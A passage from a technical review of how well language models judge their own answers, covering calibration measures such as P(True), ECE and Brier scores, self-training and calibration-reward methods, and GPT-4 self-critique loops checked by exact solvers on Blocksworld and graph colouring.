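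A worst-case bound also doesn't show how well estimates without an oracle do in ordinary cases. The worlds in the proof include ones where a model is wrong about everything, which anyone who has used a current model can rule out. In Wang's experiments, confidence tracked accuracy on MMLU but mostly did not predict the size of the calibration gap. Wang takes the second result as support for the theorem, but some of the correlations between confidence and the gap appear to rest on as few as three bins, too few to detect a relationship even if there is one.

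Other researchers have reduced calibration error without an answer key. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) starts from the finding that P(True) is better calibrated than a model's stated confidence. Using P(True) as a training signal cut ECE by 56 to 78 percent in four small models. This result is consistent with the theorem, which rules out only a method that works in every possible world.

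Without an answer key, it is hard to tell which recalibration method has worked on a given model. *Calibration without Ground Truth* compares two methods that don't use one, and the better method depended on the model. On MMLU, the paper's own method cut the ECE of Qwen3-8B from 0.175 to 0.048, about as good as recalibration with the answer key, while a rival method called DACA reached only 0.081. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, DACA cut the ECE from 0.286 to 0.034, while the paper's own method reached only 0.142.

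## Asking a model whether its own answer is right, before and after self-training

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic introduced P(True) in 2022, and their results are still the usual reason people expect a model to be a fair judge of its own answers. They tested the company's own models, with up to 52 billion parameters. Most of their results are for *pretrained* models, which have learned to continue text but have not been trained further to follow instructions or solve problems.

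"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" first tested calibration on multiple-choice questions, taking the model's confidence from the probabilities it gave the answer letters. Larger models were better calibrated, and the largest was close to perfect when the options appeared in a familiar lettered format. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made calibration worse. The models then wrote their own answers to trivia questions, arithmetic, mathematics word problems and programming tasks, and judged whether each answer was true or false. P(True), the probability a model gave to "true", was reasonably well calibrated for the largest model when the prompt included examples of such judgements, but much less so without them. It also became more accurate when the model saw several of its other attempts at the question before judging one.

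The paper also tested a model with further training from human feedback. Its probabilities were too extreme, but dividing its token scores by a constant (the *temperature*) before converting them to probabilities mostly fixed this. Models that check their own work today have usually had much more training after pretraining, so the good calibration found in 2022 may not carry over to them.

### P(True) against the probability of the answer

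Phalod compared self-checks with answer probabilities on ARC-Challenge and TruthfulQA, measuring calibration as well as ranking. The models did not write out any reasoning. For each option, Phalod computed the average log-probability of its tokens and took the highest-scoring option as the model's answer. The first confidence score was the probability of that answer after the averages were converted into probabilities that sum to 1 over the options. The second was the model's P(True) for the same answer. An answer key determined whether the answer was correct.

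The table gives the results for Phalod's default prompt. The last column is the Brier score of a verifier that gives every answer a probability equal to the model's overall accuracy.

| Test and model | Share correct | ECE, answer probability | ECE, P(True) | Brier, answer probability | Brier, P(True) | Brier, constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC: Qwen-7B | 60% | 0.166 | 0.239 | 0.268 | 0.238 | 0.240 |
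| ARC: Qwen-1.5B | 49% | 0.119 | 0.272 | 0.272 | 0.287 | 0.250 |
| ARC: Phi-2 | 53% | 0.134 | 0.064 | 0.269 | 0.204 | 0.249 |
| ARC: TinyLlama-1.1B | 28% | 0.080 | 0.538 | 0.221 | 0.492 | 0.201 |
| ARC: DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 28% | 0.383 | 0.339 | 0.427 | 0.370 | 0.201 |
| TruthfulQA: Qwen-7B | 53% | 0.123 | 0.351 | 0.260 | 0.363 | 0.249 |
| TruthfulQA: Qwen-1.5B | 44% | 0.075 | 0.307 | 0.244 | 0.355 | 0.246 |
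| TruthfulQA: Phi-2 | 47% | 0.109 | 0.073 | 0.255 | 0.242 | 0.249 |
| TruthfulQA: TinyLlama-1.1B | 27% | 0.040 | 0.591 | 0.194 | 0.552 | 0.195 |
| TruthfulQA: DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 40% | 0.399 | 0.340 | 0.419 | 0.392 | 0.240 |

P(True) was better calibrated than the answer's probability in only four of the ten cases, those with Phi-2 and the DeepSeek model. Even then, the DeepSeek model's ECE was about 0.34. TinyLlama's self-checks were the worst calibrated, with an ECE of 0.591 on TruthfulQA. Only 26.5 percent of its answers were correct, so underrating correct answers can account for at most 0.265 of that error. At least 0.326 must come from overrating wrong answers.

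Qwen-7B's P(True) ranked answers on ARC well, with the highest AUROC in the study, but its poorly calibrated probabilities left its Brier score only 0.002 better than the constant's. Correcting the probabilities bin by bin would lower the score by the average squared gap between probability and accuracy. That gap is at least the square of the ECE, which is 0.057 here, so the corrected score would be 0.181 or lower. The corrections require an answer key, though, and may not suit a different set of questions.

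The stronger alternative to P(True) for ranking answers was the answer's total log-probability, with no adjustment for length. P(True) had a higher AUROC in three of the ten cases: Phi-2 and both Qwen models on ARC. On TruthfulQA, the total did better for all five models. The comparison is slightly uneven because the total sometimes ranks a different option highest, and Phalod scored the total on the options it ranked highest.

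Phalod suggests that a model may detect shaky reasoning in its own answer but miss a fluent falsehood. This is plausible, since a misconception that produces a wrong answer will probably also lead the model to accept that answer when it checks. But TruthfulQA and ARC differ in other ways too, so the experiment can't establish the cause. The wording of the check also mattered more on TruthfulQA. When Phalod presented the check as an audit, Qwen-1.5B's AUROC rose from 0.548 to 0.620 on TruthfulQA but barely changed on ARC.

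TinyLlama and the DeepSeek model got only 28 percent of the ARC questions right, hardly better than guessing among four options. The DeepSeek model had learned to write long chains of reasoning before answering, which this set-up did not allow, so its results are weak evidence about how reasoning models judge their work in normal use.

### Calibration over rounds of self-critique

Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tracked calibration as models revised their answers. They tested Llama-2-7B-chat and the same DeepSeek model that Phalod used, on all 57 subjects of MMLU. In each round the model wrote feedback on its current answer and then revised it. In some runs the model first wrote up to 128 or 512 tokens of reasoning, and in others it had been fine-tuned on examples of self-correction. Only the fine-tuning changed the model's weights, so most of these runs are self-critique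 rather than self-training.

The paper reports that overconfidence grew over the rounds. In both models, high-confidence answers were less accurate in the fifth round than in the first. But much of the miscalibration came before any self-critique, because ECE was already high. The paper plots ECE as curves and puts the worst Llama-2 runs at no more than 0.7, with the DeepSeek model higher than Llama-2 from the start. A model that guessed randomly among four options with complete certainty would have an ECE of 0.75.

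Fine-tuning lowered Llama-2's ECE but raised the DeepSeek model's to one of the highest in the study. The paper concludes that fine-tuning, like prompting, can amplify overconfidence, but only the DeepSeek result supports this.

Huang and colleagues also compared recalibrating before the first round, after every round, and once at the end. They used a form of temperature scaling in which a small network chooses the temperature for each task. The paper is inconsistent about which schedule worked best. Recalibrating after every round reduced ECE the most according to the abstract, but recalibrating once at the end did so according to the results and conclusion. In those later sections, the other two schedules left ECE fairly high and, for Llama-2, raised it above its level with self-critique alone.

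The version in the results is easier to explain. Temperature scaling corrects a model's confidence at one moment, but another round of revision changes both the answers and the confidence, so a correction made at the start can be out of date by the end. This doesn't explain why recalibrating after every round did badly, since that schedule also ends with a recalibration. The paper suggests that the alternating rounds of self-critique dilute the effect.

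All of these figures measure confidence in answers. The models gave feedback on their answers, but the researchers took confidence from the token probabilities of the revised answer and did not ask the models for a probability that it was right. The rise in ECE means that the models became overconfident in their answers. It does not measure whether their criticisms were right, or how often a mistaken criticism led them to abandon a correct answer.

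### Training on correct solutions only

*EPICAR* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, January 2026) measured a model's verdicts on its own answers before and after self-training. The study started from STaR, a widely used 2022 method that trains a model in rounds on its own solutions, keeping only those that an answer key confirms.

EpiCaR also uses the model's wrong solutions. After each round, the model trains on its correct solutions as before, and also trains to say whether a given solution is correct, answering "yes" for correct solutions and "no" for wrong ones. EpiCaR forces each solution to finish in the required format, because otherwise a correct solution with a formatting error would be labeled "no" and teach the model to reject correct solutions. An answer key supplies all the labels, so the model learns to judge its solutions without acting on its own verdicts.

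The researchers trained six models for three rounds on MATH, a set of competition problems. They measured confidence as the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no", which is the same measure as P(True) but with different answer words.

| Model | ECE before | ECE after STaR | ECE after EpiCaR | AUROC before | AUROC after STaR | AUROC after EpiCaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
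| Llama-3-1B | 0.841 | 0.838 | 0.871 | 0.525 | 0.491 | 0.573 |
| Llama-3-3B | 0.376 | 0.382 | 0.108 | 0.555 | 0.562 | 0.568 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.496 | 0.494 | 0.415 | 0.544 | 0.570 | 0.595 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 0.101 | 0.124 | 0.297 | 0.408 | 0.430 | 0.637 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 0.093 | 0.273 | 0.137 | 0.676 | 0.765 | 0.835 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.196 | 0.179 | 0.131 | 0.727 | 0.710 | 0.797 |

In Yeom and colleagues' table, STaR raised ECE sharply in one of six models, Qwen-3-4B, and changed it by less than 0.03 in the other five. It also improved the ranking of solutions in four of the six. These results don't support their claim that STaR consistently damages calibration.

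The evidence that EpiCaR helps is stronger, though uneven. EpiCaR ranked solutions better than STaR in every model and had lower ECE in all but the two smallest. It also solved slightly more problems in every model except Llama-3-1B, where it solved slightly fewer.

The most striking improvement, Llama-3-3B's fall in ECE from 0.376 to 0.108, is less impressive than it looks because the model solved only 8.6 percent of the problems. Answering "no" with complete certainty every time would have given it an ECE and a Brier score of 0.086, better than the 0.108 and 0.097 it achieved. Most of its training examples for the second task were probably labelled "no", so it may have learned little more than to doubt every answer. Its AUROC of 0.568 fits that explanation. The results for the larger Qwen models are more convincing. After EpiCaR, Qwen-3-8B had a Brier score of 0.206, compared with 0.250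 for a constant probability equal to its accuracy.

The researchers then tested the models on GSM8K, which has easier word problems that were not used in training. Qwen-3-8B solved 89 percent of them after EpiCaR, but its ECE was 0.364, compared with 0.215 both before training and after STaR. Most of this error came from underconfidence. Only 10.5 percent of the solutions were wrong, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.105 of the ECE, and underconfidence for at least 0.259. The model's average confidence was between 0.53 and 0.74. Qwen-3-1.7B did worse, with 79 percent of its solutions correct and an average confidence of at most 0.54.

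Probabilities learned on hard problems tend to be too low for easy ones, where fewer solutions are wrong. The model can still rank correct solutions above wrong ones (Qwen-3-8B's AUROC on GSM8K rose from 0.654 to 0.722), but a rejection threshold chosen on MATH could reject many more correct solutions on GSM8K.

### Why filters and binary rewards allow confident errors

Suppose a share $q$ of some group of similar solutions is correct, and the model gives each one a probability $c$ of "yes". If the model trained its self-check on the correct solutions alone, every label would be "yes" and the training loss would be $-\log c$. That is lowest at $c = 1$, whatever $q$ is. With the wrong solutions included, the average loss is

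$$-q\log c - (1-q)\log(1-c),$$

which is lowest at $c = q$. The wrong solutions are what make it costly to answer "yes" too confidently.

STaR's training includes no self-check. STaR discards a wrong solution whether the model would have given it a P(True) of 0.95 or 0.05, so training doesn't correct the overconfident 0.95, but it doesn't directly push P(True) upwards either. Any change in P(True) is a side effect of training on solutions, which may be why ECE rose so much in one model and hardly moved in others.

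Reinforcement learning with a binary reward has the same gap, because the reward doesn't depend on the model's assessment of its solution. *Prospective Hindsight* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "hindsight trap" and expresses it as an equation in which solutions with the same outcome receive the same average update, whatever the model predicted. The equation is too strong, because a model tends to predict success on different problems from those where it predicts failure, and the updates differ with the problem. But the argument only requires that the reward not depend on the prediction, which is true.

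Zhang and colleagues have the model predict success, failure or uncertainty for each attempt before it learns the result, then give more weight in the update to attempts where the prediction was wrong. They tested this with 50 percent extra weight on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model training on science questions. By the end of training, the model failed on 20.9 percent of the attempts it had expected to succeed, compared with 34.2 percent under ordinary training. Average accuracy rose from 63.0 to 65.7 percent. In a control run that gave extra weight to all failures, predicted or not, the failure rate among expected successes was 25.0 percent. Most of the improvement on this task therefore came from giving failures more weight, and a smaller part came from using the predictions.

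This method never rewards the prediction itself. If the predictions become more accurate, it is because the same model weights produce both the solutions and the predictions, and improving the solutions happens to improve the predictions too. In multi-turn conversations, with the largest extra weight, the model came to predict failure nearly every time. As a result, the share of predicted successes that were actually failures fell to 2.5 percent, the lowest in that set of runs.

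### A reward that makes honesty the best policy

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, put confidence into the reward directly. In their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), the model solves the problem and then states a probability $p$ that its answer is correct. With $y = 1$ for a correct answer and $y = 0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = y - \lambda(y-p)^2.$$

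The second term is the Brier score of a single answer, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. If the answer has a probability $q$ of being correct, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = q - \lambda\bigl[q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2\bigr].$$

To find the best $p$, take the derivative:

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[R]}{dp} = 2\lambda(q-p).$$

This is positive when $p$ is below $q$ and negative when it is above, so the expected reward is highest when the model states the true probability, $p = q$. For an answer with a 30 percent chance of being right and $\lambda = 1$, claiming 0.9 earns −0.27 on average, while claiming 0.3 earns 0.09. Under a binary reward, both claims earn 0.3 on average.

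The reward must also not tempt the model to give worse answers so that its confidence is easier to get right. Substituting $p = q$ gives an expected reward of

$$q - \lambda q(1-q),$$

which is $q^2$ when $\lambda = 1$. It rises with $q$ as long as $\lambda$ is at most 1, so the model always gains from a better answer. With $\lambda = 2$ this fails. An honest attempt with a 25 percent chance of success earns −0.125 on average, and a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 earns 0. A logarithmic penalty has this problem at any weight, because for answers with a small enough chance of success it grows faster than the reward for being right.

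The derivation depends on where $y$ comes from. If $y$ comes from an answer key, the best $p$ is the probability that the answer is correct. If $y$ is the model's own verdict, the best $p$ is the probability that the model accepts the answer, and a model can predict its own verdicts perfectly even when they are mistaken.

Damani and colleagues reported that RLCR gave much better calibration than ordinary reinforcement learning, with no loss of accuracy. A later comparison by Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, was less favourable to RLCR. They retrained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model separately with RLCR, ordinary reinforcement learning on correctness, and their own method, RLCM. They tested all three versions on five mathematics benchmarks and several others, including GPQA's science questions.

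| Training | Accuracy, five mathematics tests | ECE, five mathematics tests | ECE, MATH-500 (easier) | ECE, AIME 2025 (harder) | ECE, GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 54.3% | 0.101 | 0.132 | 0.155 | 0.263 |
| Correctness only | 62.1% | 0.130 | 0.203 | 0.195 | 0.054 |
| RLCR | 61.0% | 0.189 | 0.065 | 0.321 | 0.517 |
| RLCM | 61.8% | 0.091 | 0.133 | 0.123 | 0.044 |

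RLCR had the lowest ECE of the four on MATH-500 and the highest on the other tests shown. The paper reports that all of RLCR's ECE came from overconfident bins, so its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. This gives about 0.95 on MATH-500, where it solved 89 percent of the problems, and 0.68 on AIME 2025, where it solved 36 percent. Its confidence was lower on the harder problems, but it fell only about half as much as its accuracy.

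The confidence scores are not directly comparable, because the RLCR model writes its confidence as a number, while the other three rely on a *probe*, a small network that estimates confidence from the model's internal state and was trained on labelled examples of correct and wrong answers. The retrained RLCR model also got only 17 percent of the GPQA questions right, below the 25 percent expected from random guessing on a four-choice test, so something other than calibration probably went wrong there.

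A further experiment by Wang and colleagues removes some of this doubt. They added a Brier term on the final answer to their own set-up, with the same kind of probe and a weight of 0.1, and still got an ECE of 0.317 on AIME 2025. The derivation above doesn't quite cover this case, because the model can't set the probe's output as freely as it can write down a number. They also varied the weight and found that better calibration generally came with lower accuracy. This is consistent with the derivation, which describes the best possible behaviour, not whether or how quickly training reaches it.

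RLCM interrupts the model at several points in its reasoning and makes it answer immediately several times at each one. A point counts as good if at least half of these answers are right, and bad otherwise. The model's extra reward is the probe's average confidence at the good points minus its average confidence at the bad ones, which does not require confidence to match accuracy.

That reward alone does not favour calibrated probabilities, since it is largest when the probe outputs 1 at every good point and 0 at every bad one. The incentive for calibration comes from the probe's own training, which uses the same logarithmic loss as EpiCaR's "yes" and "no" examples. The reward encourages the model to reason in a way that makes good and bad points easier for the probe to distinguish. All of RLCM's ECE on MATH-500 came from underconfidence, a weakness that matters for rejections. Its average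 confidence was about 0.76 on problems it solved 89 percent of the time.

### What is known about the rejections

None of these papers reports the accuracy of rejections below a threshold fixed in advance. Yeom and colleagues and Wang and colleagues report only averages over all verdicts. Huang and colleagues plot accuracy at each level of confidence, but for answers rather than verdicts. The 2022 paper on P(True) compared overall accuracy with accuracy among answers scoring above 0.5, which tests acceptances rather than rejections.

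Zhang and colleagues do count false rejections, which are attempts that succeeded after the model predicted they would fail. In single-turn tasks these were rare, at 2.7 percent of all attempts over the course of training, compared with 34.1 percent for attempts that failed after the model predicted success. In multi-turn conversations the pattern reversed. In the run that combined two training methods, 34.5 percent of all attempts were false rejections, and only 4 to 5 percent were failures the model had expected to succeed. Its rejection accuracy was therefore at most about 64 percent, and it would have been that high only if every other attempt was a correctly predicted failure. However, another language model judged success in these conversations, so some of the apparent false rejections may be the judge's mistakes.

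Phalod comes closest to isolating low-confidence verdicts, because the paper reports the error rate that remains after dropping the 20 percent of answers with the lowest confidence. Let $e$ be the overall error rate and $e_{80}$ the error rate among the 80 percent that remain. The share of wrong answers in the lowest fifth is then

$$\frac{e - 0.8\,e_{80}}{0.2}.$$

For Qwen-7B on ARC, $e$ is 0.398 and $e_{80}$ is 0.271, which gives 0.906. Rounding in the published figures can shift these results by about half a percentage point.

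| Test and model | Wrong overall | Wrong in lowest fifth by P(True) | Wrong in lowest fifth by answer probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC: Qwen-7B | 40% | 91% | 51% |
| ARC: Qwen-1.5B | 51% | 82% | 60% |
| ARC: Phi-2 | 47% | 78% | 54% |
| ARC: TinyLlama-1.1B | 72% | 77% | 72% |
| ARC: DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 72% | 71% | 73% |
| TruthfulQA: Qwen-7B | 47% | 78% | 58% |
| TruthfulQA: Qwen-1.5B | 56% | 63% | 69% |
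| TruthfulQA: Phi-2 | 53% | 68% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA: TinyLlama-1.1B | 74% | 58% | 79% |
| TruthfulQA: DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 60% | 63% | 74% |

Qwen-7B's rejections on ARC are much more accurate than its calibration would suggest. P(True) had an ECE of 0.239, worse than the 0.166 for the answer's probability. Yet if the fifth of answers with the lowest P(True) were discarded, about nine in ten of them would be wrong, compared with only about half if the fifth with the lowest answer probability were discarded. On TruthfulQA, TinyLlama's answers with the lowest P(True) were correct more often than its answers overall, so discarding them would lower accuracy.

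The lowest fifth is chosen by rank rather than by a probability threshold, so the answers in it are not strictly confident rejections. TinyLlama overrates its answers so heavily that even the ones it doubts most may have a P(True) well above 0.1. A system that rejects only answers with a P(True) below 0.1 might therefore reject far fewer than a fifth of a model's answers, or none, and the published figures aren't enough to work out how accurate those rejections would be.

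## Plans and puzzles checked by exact solvers

Block-stacking plans are useful for counting right and wrong rejections because a program can decide exactly whether a plan works. In Blocksworld, a standard problem in AI planning, a robot hand has to rearrange blocks into given stacks. It can hold one block at a time and can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it. A program called VAL simulates the plan one action at a time, checking that the rules allow each action and that the final stacks match the goal. If a blue block sits on a red one and the plan starts by picking up the red block, VAL reports that the first action breaks a rule. Unlike a software test suite, VAL is guaranteed to accept every valid plan, however unusual, and reject every invalid one.

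### A hundred plans judged by GPT-4

Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, had GPT-4 write and judge its own plans for 100 random Blocksworld problems. They gave it the rules and a solved example and asked for a plan. In a second prompt, they asked it whether the plan was valid and, if not, what was wrong with it. If GPT-4 rejected the plan, they sent back its criticism and asked for a new plan. The loop stopped at the first acceptance or after 15 rounds, and the plan validator VAL then checked the final plan for each problem.

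| | VAL: valid | VAL: invalid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4 accepts** | 54 | 38 | 92 |
| **GPT-4 rejects** | 1 | 7 | 8 |

GPT-4 accepted 54 of the 55 valid plans, but also 38 of the 45 invalid ones, a false acceptance rate of 84 percent. Only 59 percent of the plans it accepted were valid. Seven of its eight rejections were correct, a rejection accuracy of 87.5 percent, but eight rejections are too few for a reliable estimate (the 95 percent Wilson interval is 53 to 98 percent). GPT-4 gave no probabilities, so there is no way to tell which rejections were confident.

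Another weakness of the table is that it covers only final plans. The loop produced an average of 3.48 plans per problem, or 348 in all. GPT-4 rejected 256 of these, and the table shows VAL's findings for only 8 of those rejections. The loop also stops when GPT-4 accepts a plan, so most final plans will be accepted ones however good the verifier is. If the other 248 rejected plans were all invalid, GPT-4 accepted 38 of 293 invalid plans, or 13 percent. If they were all valid, its false acceptance rate was 84 percent, so the rate over the whole run was between 13 and 84 percent.

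The results for the whole loop don't have this problem. GPT-4 solved 40 of the 100 problems with a single attempt, 55 with self-critique, and 88 when VAL checked its plans instead.

### Error rates on four tasks

*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024), a larger study, tested GPT-4's verdicts outside the loop on four tasks, each with a program as the oracle. In Game of 24, which is similar to Countdown, the player combines four numbers to make 24. In graph colouring, the solver assigns colours to numbered points so that no two connected points share a colour. The other two tasks were Blocksworld and Mystery Blocksworld. Mystery Blocksworld keeps the same rules but replaces the words with unrelated ones. For example, one action is called "succumb" and requires a condition called "pain".

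GPT-4 judged a mix of correct solutions, solutions with deliberate or random errors, and its own solutions. The rejection accuracies below are calculated from the paper's counts.

| Task | Share wrong | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | Rejection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 74.9% | 10.4% | 20.7% | 92.8% |
| Graph colouring | 76.4% | 6.5% | 95.8% | 76.0% |
| Blocksworld | 69.0% | 18.6% | 15.5% | 92.1% |
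| Mystery Blocksworld | 79.4% | 0.5% | 97.1% | 79.8% |

The Blocksworld row is less certain than the others because the paper reports an overall accuracy of 71.8 percent, but its error counts imply 82.4 percent.

In graph colouring, GPT-4 rejected 96 percent of the correct solutions and 93 percent of the wrong ones. Its rejections therefore didn't help separate wrong solutions from correct ones, and their accuracy was about the same as the share of solutions that were wrong. GPT-4 did hardly better in Mystery Blocksworld, where it rejected all 100 of the plans it had written itself. Because 97 of those plans were invalid, its rejections were 97 percent accurate, even though it showed no skill at telling valid plans from invalid ones.

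GPT-4 missed its own mistakes much more often than mistakes the researchers invented, according to breakdowns in the paper's appendix. In Game of 24, it accepted 10 percent of the invented wrong expressions but 35 percent of its own (25 of 71). In Blocksworld, with a prompt that asked for the error in a set format, it accepted 11 percent of the invented invalid plans and 38 percent of its own (17 of 45). A verifier that does well on invented errors may still judge its own work poorly. GPT-4's rejections of its own solutions were more reliable than its acceptances, with 46 of 50 rejections correct in Game of 24 and 28 of 30 in Blocksworld.

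### How a revision loop loses a correct answer

Stechly and colleagues also ran the full self-critique loop on 100 problems per task. The share solved rose from 40 to 55 percent in Blocksworld but fell from 16 to 2 percent in graph colouring. It also fell from 5 to 3 percent in Game of 24 and from 4 to 0 percent in Mystery Blocksworld, but those drops are small enough to be chance.

If GPT-4's first colouring of a graph is correct, it still rejects that colouring 96 times in 100 at the measured rate. The loop then puts the rejected colouring in the next prompt, marked as incorrect, with a list of supposed clashes, and does not keep it as a possible final answer. GPT-4 writes a different colouring, which is probably wrong, and judges it in turn. If it keeps rejecting, the loop returns the colouring from round 15, even though the one from round 1 was correct. Stechly and colleagues found that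 accuracy began falling immediately and got worse with more rounds.

False rejections alone don't explain a fall from 16 to 2 percent, however, because a loop that throws away correct answers also throws away wrong ones. Let $q$ be the chance that an attempt is correct, and assume for now that it is the same in every round. With false rejection rate $f$ and rejection recall $r$, an attempt is correct and accepted with probability $a = q(1-f)$, and wrong and accepted with probability $b = (1-q)(1-r)$. The chance of a rejection is $s = 1-a-b$. After at most $n$ rounds, the loop returns a correct answer with probability

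$$\frac{a\,(1-s^{\,n-1})}{1-s} + s^{\,n-1}q.$$

The first term covers loops that stop before the last round because the verifier accepts an answer. The second covers loops that reach the last round and return that attempt regardless of the verdict. If the verifier rejects correct and wrong answers equally often, the expression equals $q$, so the verifier does no harm on average. With GPT-4's rates for graph colouring, $q = 0.16$ and $n = 15$, the expression equals 0.13.

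The loop actually solved 2 percent, so GPT-4's later attempts must have been worse than its first ones. The feedback is probably the reason, because telling the model that a correct colouring is wrong leads it to change colours that were fine, and the criticisms were often invented. GPT-4 judged 100 correct colourings and, in 72 of them, claimed an edge that did not exist. In one run reproduced in the paper, it objected that points 0 and 3 were connected and had the same colour, but the graph has no edge between them.

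### Replacing the critic with an exact checker

An exact checker never rejects a correct answer, so the loop keeps any correct answer the model gives. Stechly and colleagues used such a checker instead of having GPT-4 check its own answers, and varied how much feedback GPT-4 received. In one version, the feedback was only that the answer was wrong, and in the next it included the first error. In another version, which they call sampling, GPT-4 received no feedback and got the same prompt each time, with no record of earlier attempts, until the checker accepted an answer or the attempts ran out.

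| Task | One attempt | Self-critique | Checker, "wrong" only | Checker, first error | 15 samples | 25 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 38% | 28% | 42% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 37% | 40% | 44% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 87% | 68% | 72% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 8% | 9% | 14% |

Repeated attempts and a reliable verdict account for nearly all of the improvement on three of the tasks. In Game of 24, 15 samples did worse than feedback, but 25 did better than either kind of feedback, and each sample takes less compute because the prompt doesn't grow with every failure. Where the researchers tried telling GPT-4 about every error, it did slightly worse than when they told it about only the first.

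In Blocksworld, naming the first error raised the share of problems solved from 60 to 87 percent, a difference too large to be chance with 100 problems. The paper does not mention this exception when it describes the differences between kinds of feedback as very small. Valmeekam and colleagues found a smaller difference on 50 problems, 74 percent against 86. So the content of an accurate critique can matter in planning.

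Forty of the Blocksworld plans that GPT-4 wrote contained an action that the rules did not allow. GPT-4 rejected 25 of these when it checked them, but it never correctly identified the first such action and the condition it violated. Even its correct rejections therefore provided little useful information for the next attempt beyond the fact that the plan was wrong.

### Later models and better instructions

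These results come from GPT-4 with short prompts, and the prompts caused part of the problem. When Stechly and colleagues asked GPT-4 to reason step by step before its verdict, its false rejection rate in Game of 24 fell from 20.7 to 4.3 percent and its false acceptance rate fell to 0.2 percent. The loop then solved 32 percent of the problems, close to the 38 percent it solved with an exact checker. But in graph colouring, GPT-4 still had a false rejection rate of 60 percent, and the loop solved none of the problems. In Blocksworld, step-by-step checking reduced false acceptances but increased false rejections, and the loop solved about as many problems as before (53 percent).

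In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) took prompting much further, using models from October 2024, mainly Gemini 1.5 Pro. Their critique prompt gave the model the rules in a formal planning language and told it to take each action in turn, check its conditions, and write out the resulting state, roughly as VAL does. On Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, self-critique raised the share solved from 49.8 to 85.5 percent. Taking the majority of five verdicts on each plan raised it to 89.3 percent, and using VAL as the verifier instead gave 91.5 percent.

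The instruction to check each action was essential. On a set of larger problems, the model solved about 56 percent at the first attempt and 79.5 percent after self-critique. When a general request to reason about the plan replaced the rules and step-by-step instructions, it solved only 57.5 percent. Model calls fell from 6,100 to 3,400 for 1,000 problems, so the model rejected far fewer plans. When Bohnet and colleagues used plain-language prompts like those in the GPT-4 studies, without step-by-step reasoning, self-critique raised Gemini's score only from 18.5 to 19.2 percent. Even with the best prompts, most remaining errors were false acceptances, and false rejections were very rare.

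Reasoning models have since become much better at both writing and judging plans. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) tested models including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on writing plans, giving them one attempt per task and checking the results with VAL. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025) compared how well GPT-5 and the older GPT-4o judged plans from the PlanBench benchmark. GPT-4o wrongly rejected 32 percent of the valid plans, and its reported scores imply a rejection accuracy of about 69 percent. GPT-5's scores imply a rejection accuracy of 99.5 percent and are consistent with one false acceptance and one false rejection in about 490 plans.

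GPT-5 did not write those plans, though, and GPT-4's record suggests that a model has more trouble catching its own mistakes. If only 1 percent of the plans had been invalid, as might happen with a good planner, about a quarter of GPT-5's rejections would have been wrong at the same apparent error rates.

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the GPT-4 loop with a reasoning model from 2025 or 2026. The closest test is *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025), whose nine sets of problems include Sudoku and a logic puzzle called 3SAT, both checked by rule. It measures gain as the precision of a model's acceptances minus the share of problems the model solves without checking. This is the most that resampling until the model accepts an answer could add. The gain was minimal when the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 reasoning models checked their own solutions, partly because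 a model that already solves 90 percent of the problems can gain at most 10 points. But stronger solvers also accepted a larger share of their own wrong answers, which isn't explained by their making fewer mistakes. These figures are averages over all nine sets, so results for the two puzzles may differ.

Lu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models gain little from a second check because they already check their work while solving. They searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96 percent of Qwen3's outputs and 73 percent of DeepSeek's, compared with 1 to 2 percent for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. These phrases don't prove that the models checked anything. If they did check, the wrong answers that reach the verifier are ones that the same model has already checked and accepted.

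## Mathematical proofs: whether the reported error is real

When GPT-4 checked its own illegal Blocksworld plans, it often rejected them correctly but never named the right error. This was easy to see because a program could check the plans exactly. Programs can also check proofs written in a formal language, but most proofs are in ordinary prose, so researchers have to compare a verifier's criticisms with what experts find.

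### A right verdict for the wrong reason

Suppose a proof goes from $x^2 = 9$ to $x = 3$ and relies on that result in later steps. The flaw is the missing case $x = -3$. A verifier might reject the proof because "it never shows that 9 has a square root". It is right to reject the proof, even though the error it reports isn't real. If the model revises the proof in response, it adds an unnecessary line and still omits the case $x = -3$.

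*Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026) reports a case in which an 8-billion-parameter model checked a solution to a counting problem. The solution's answer was 54, and the correct answer is 48. The model rejected the solution, but in its explanation it recalculated 54 and concluded that the answer was correct.

Rejection accuracy counts the rejection of a flawed proof as a success whether or not the reported error is real. A stricter measure counts only the correct rejections that report a real error. If 90 percent of rejections are correct and 60 percent of those report a real error, the stricter measure is 54 percent (0.90 × 0.60).

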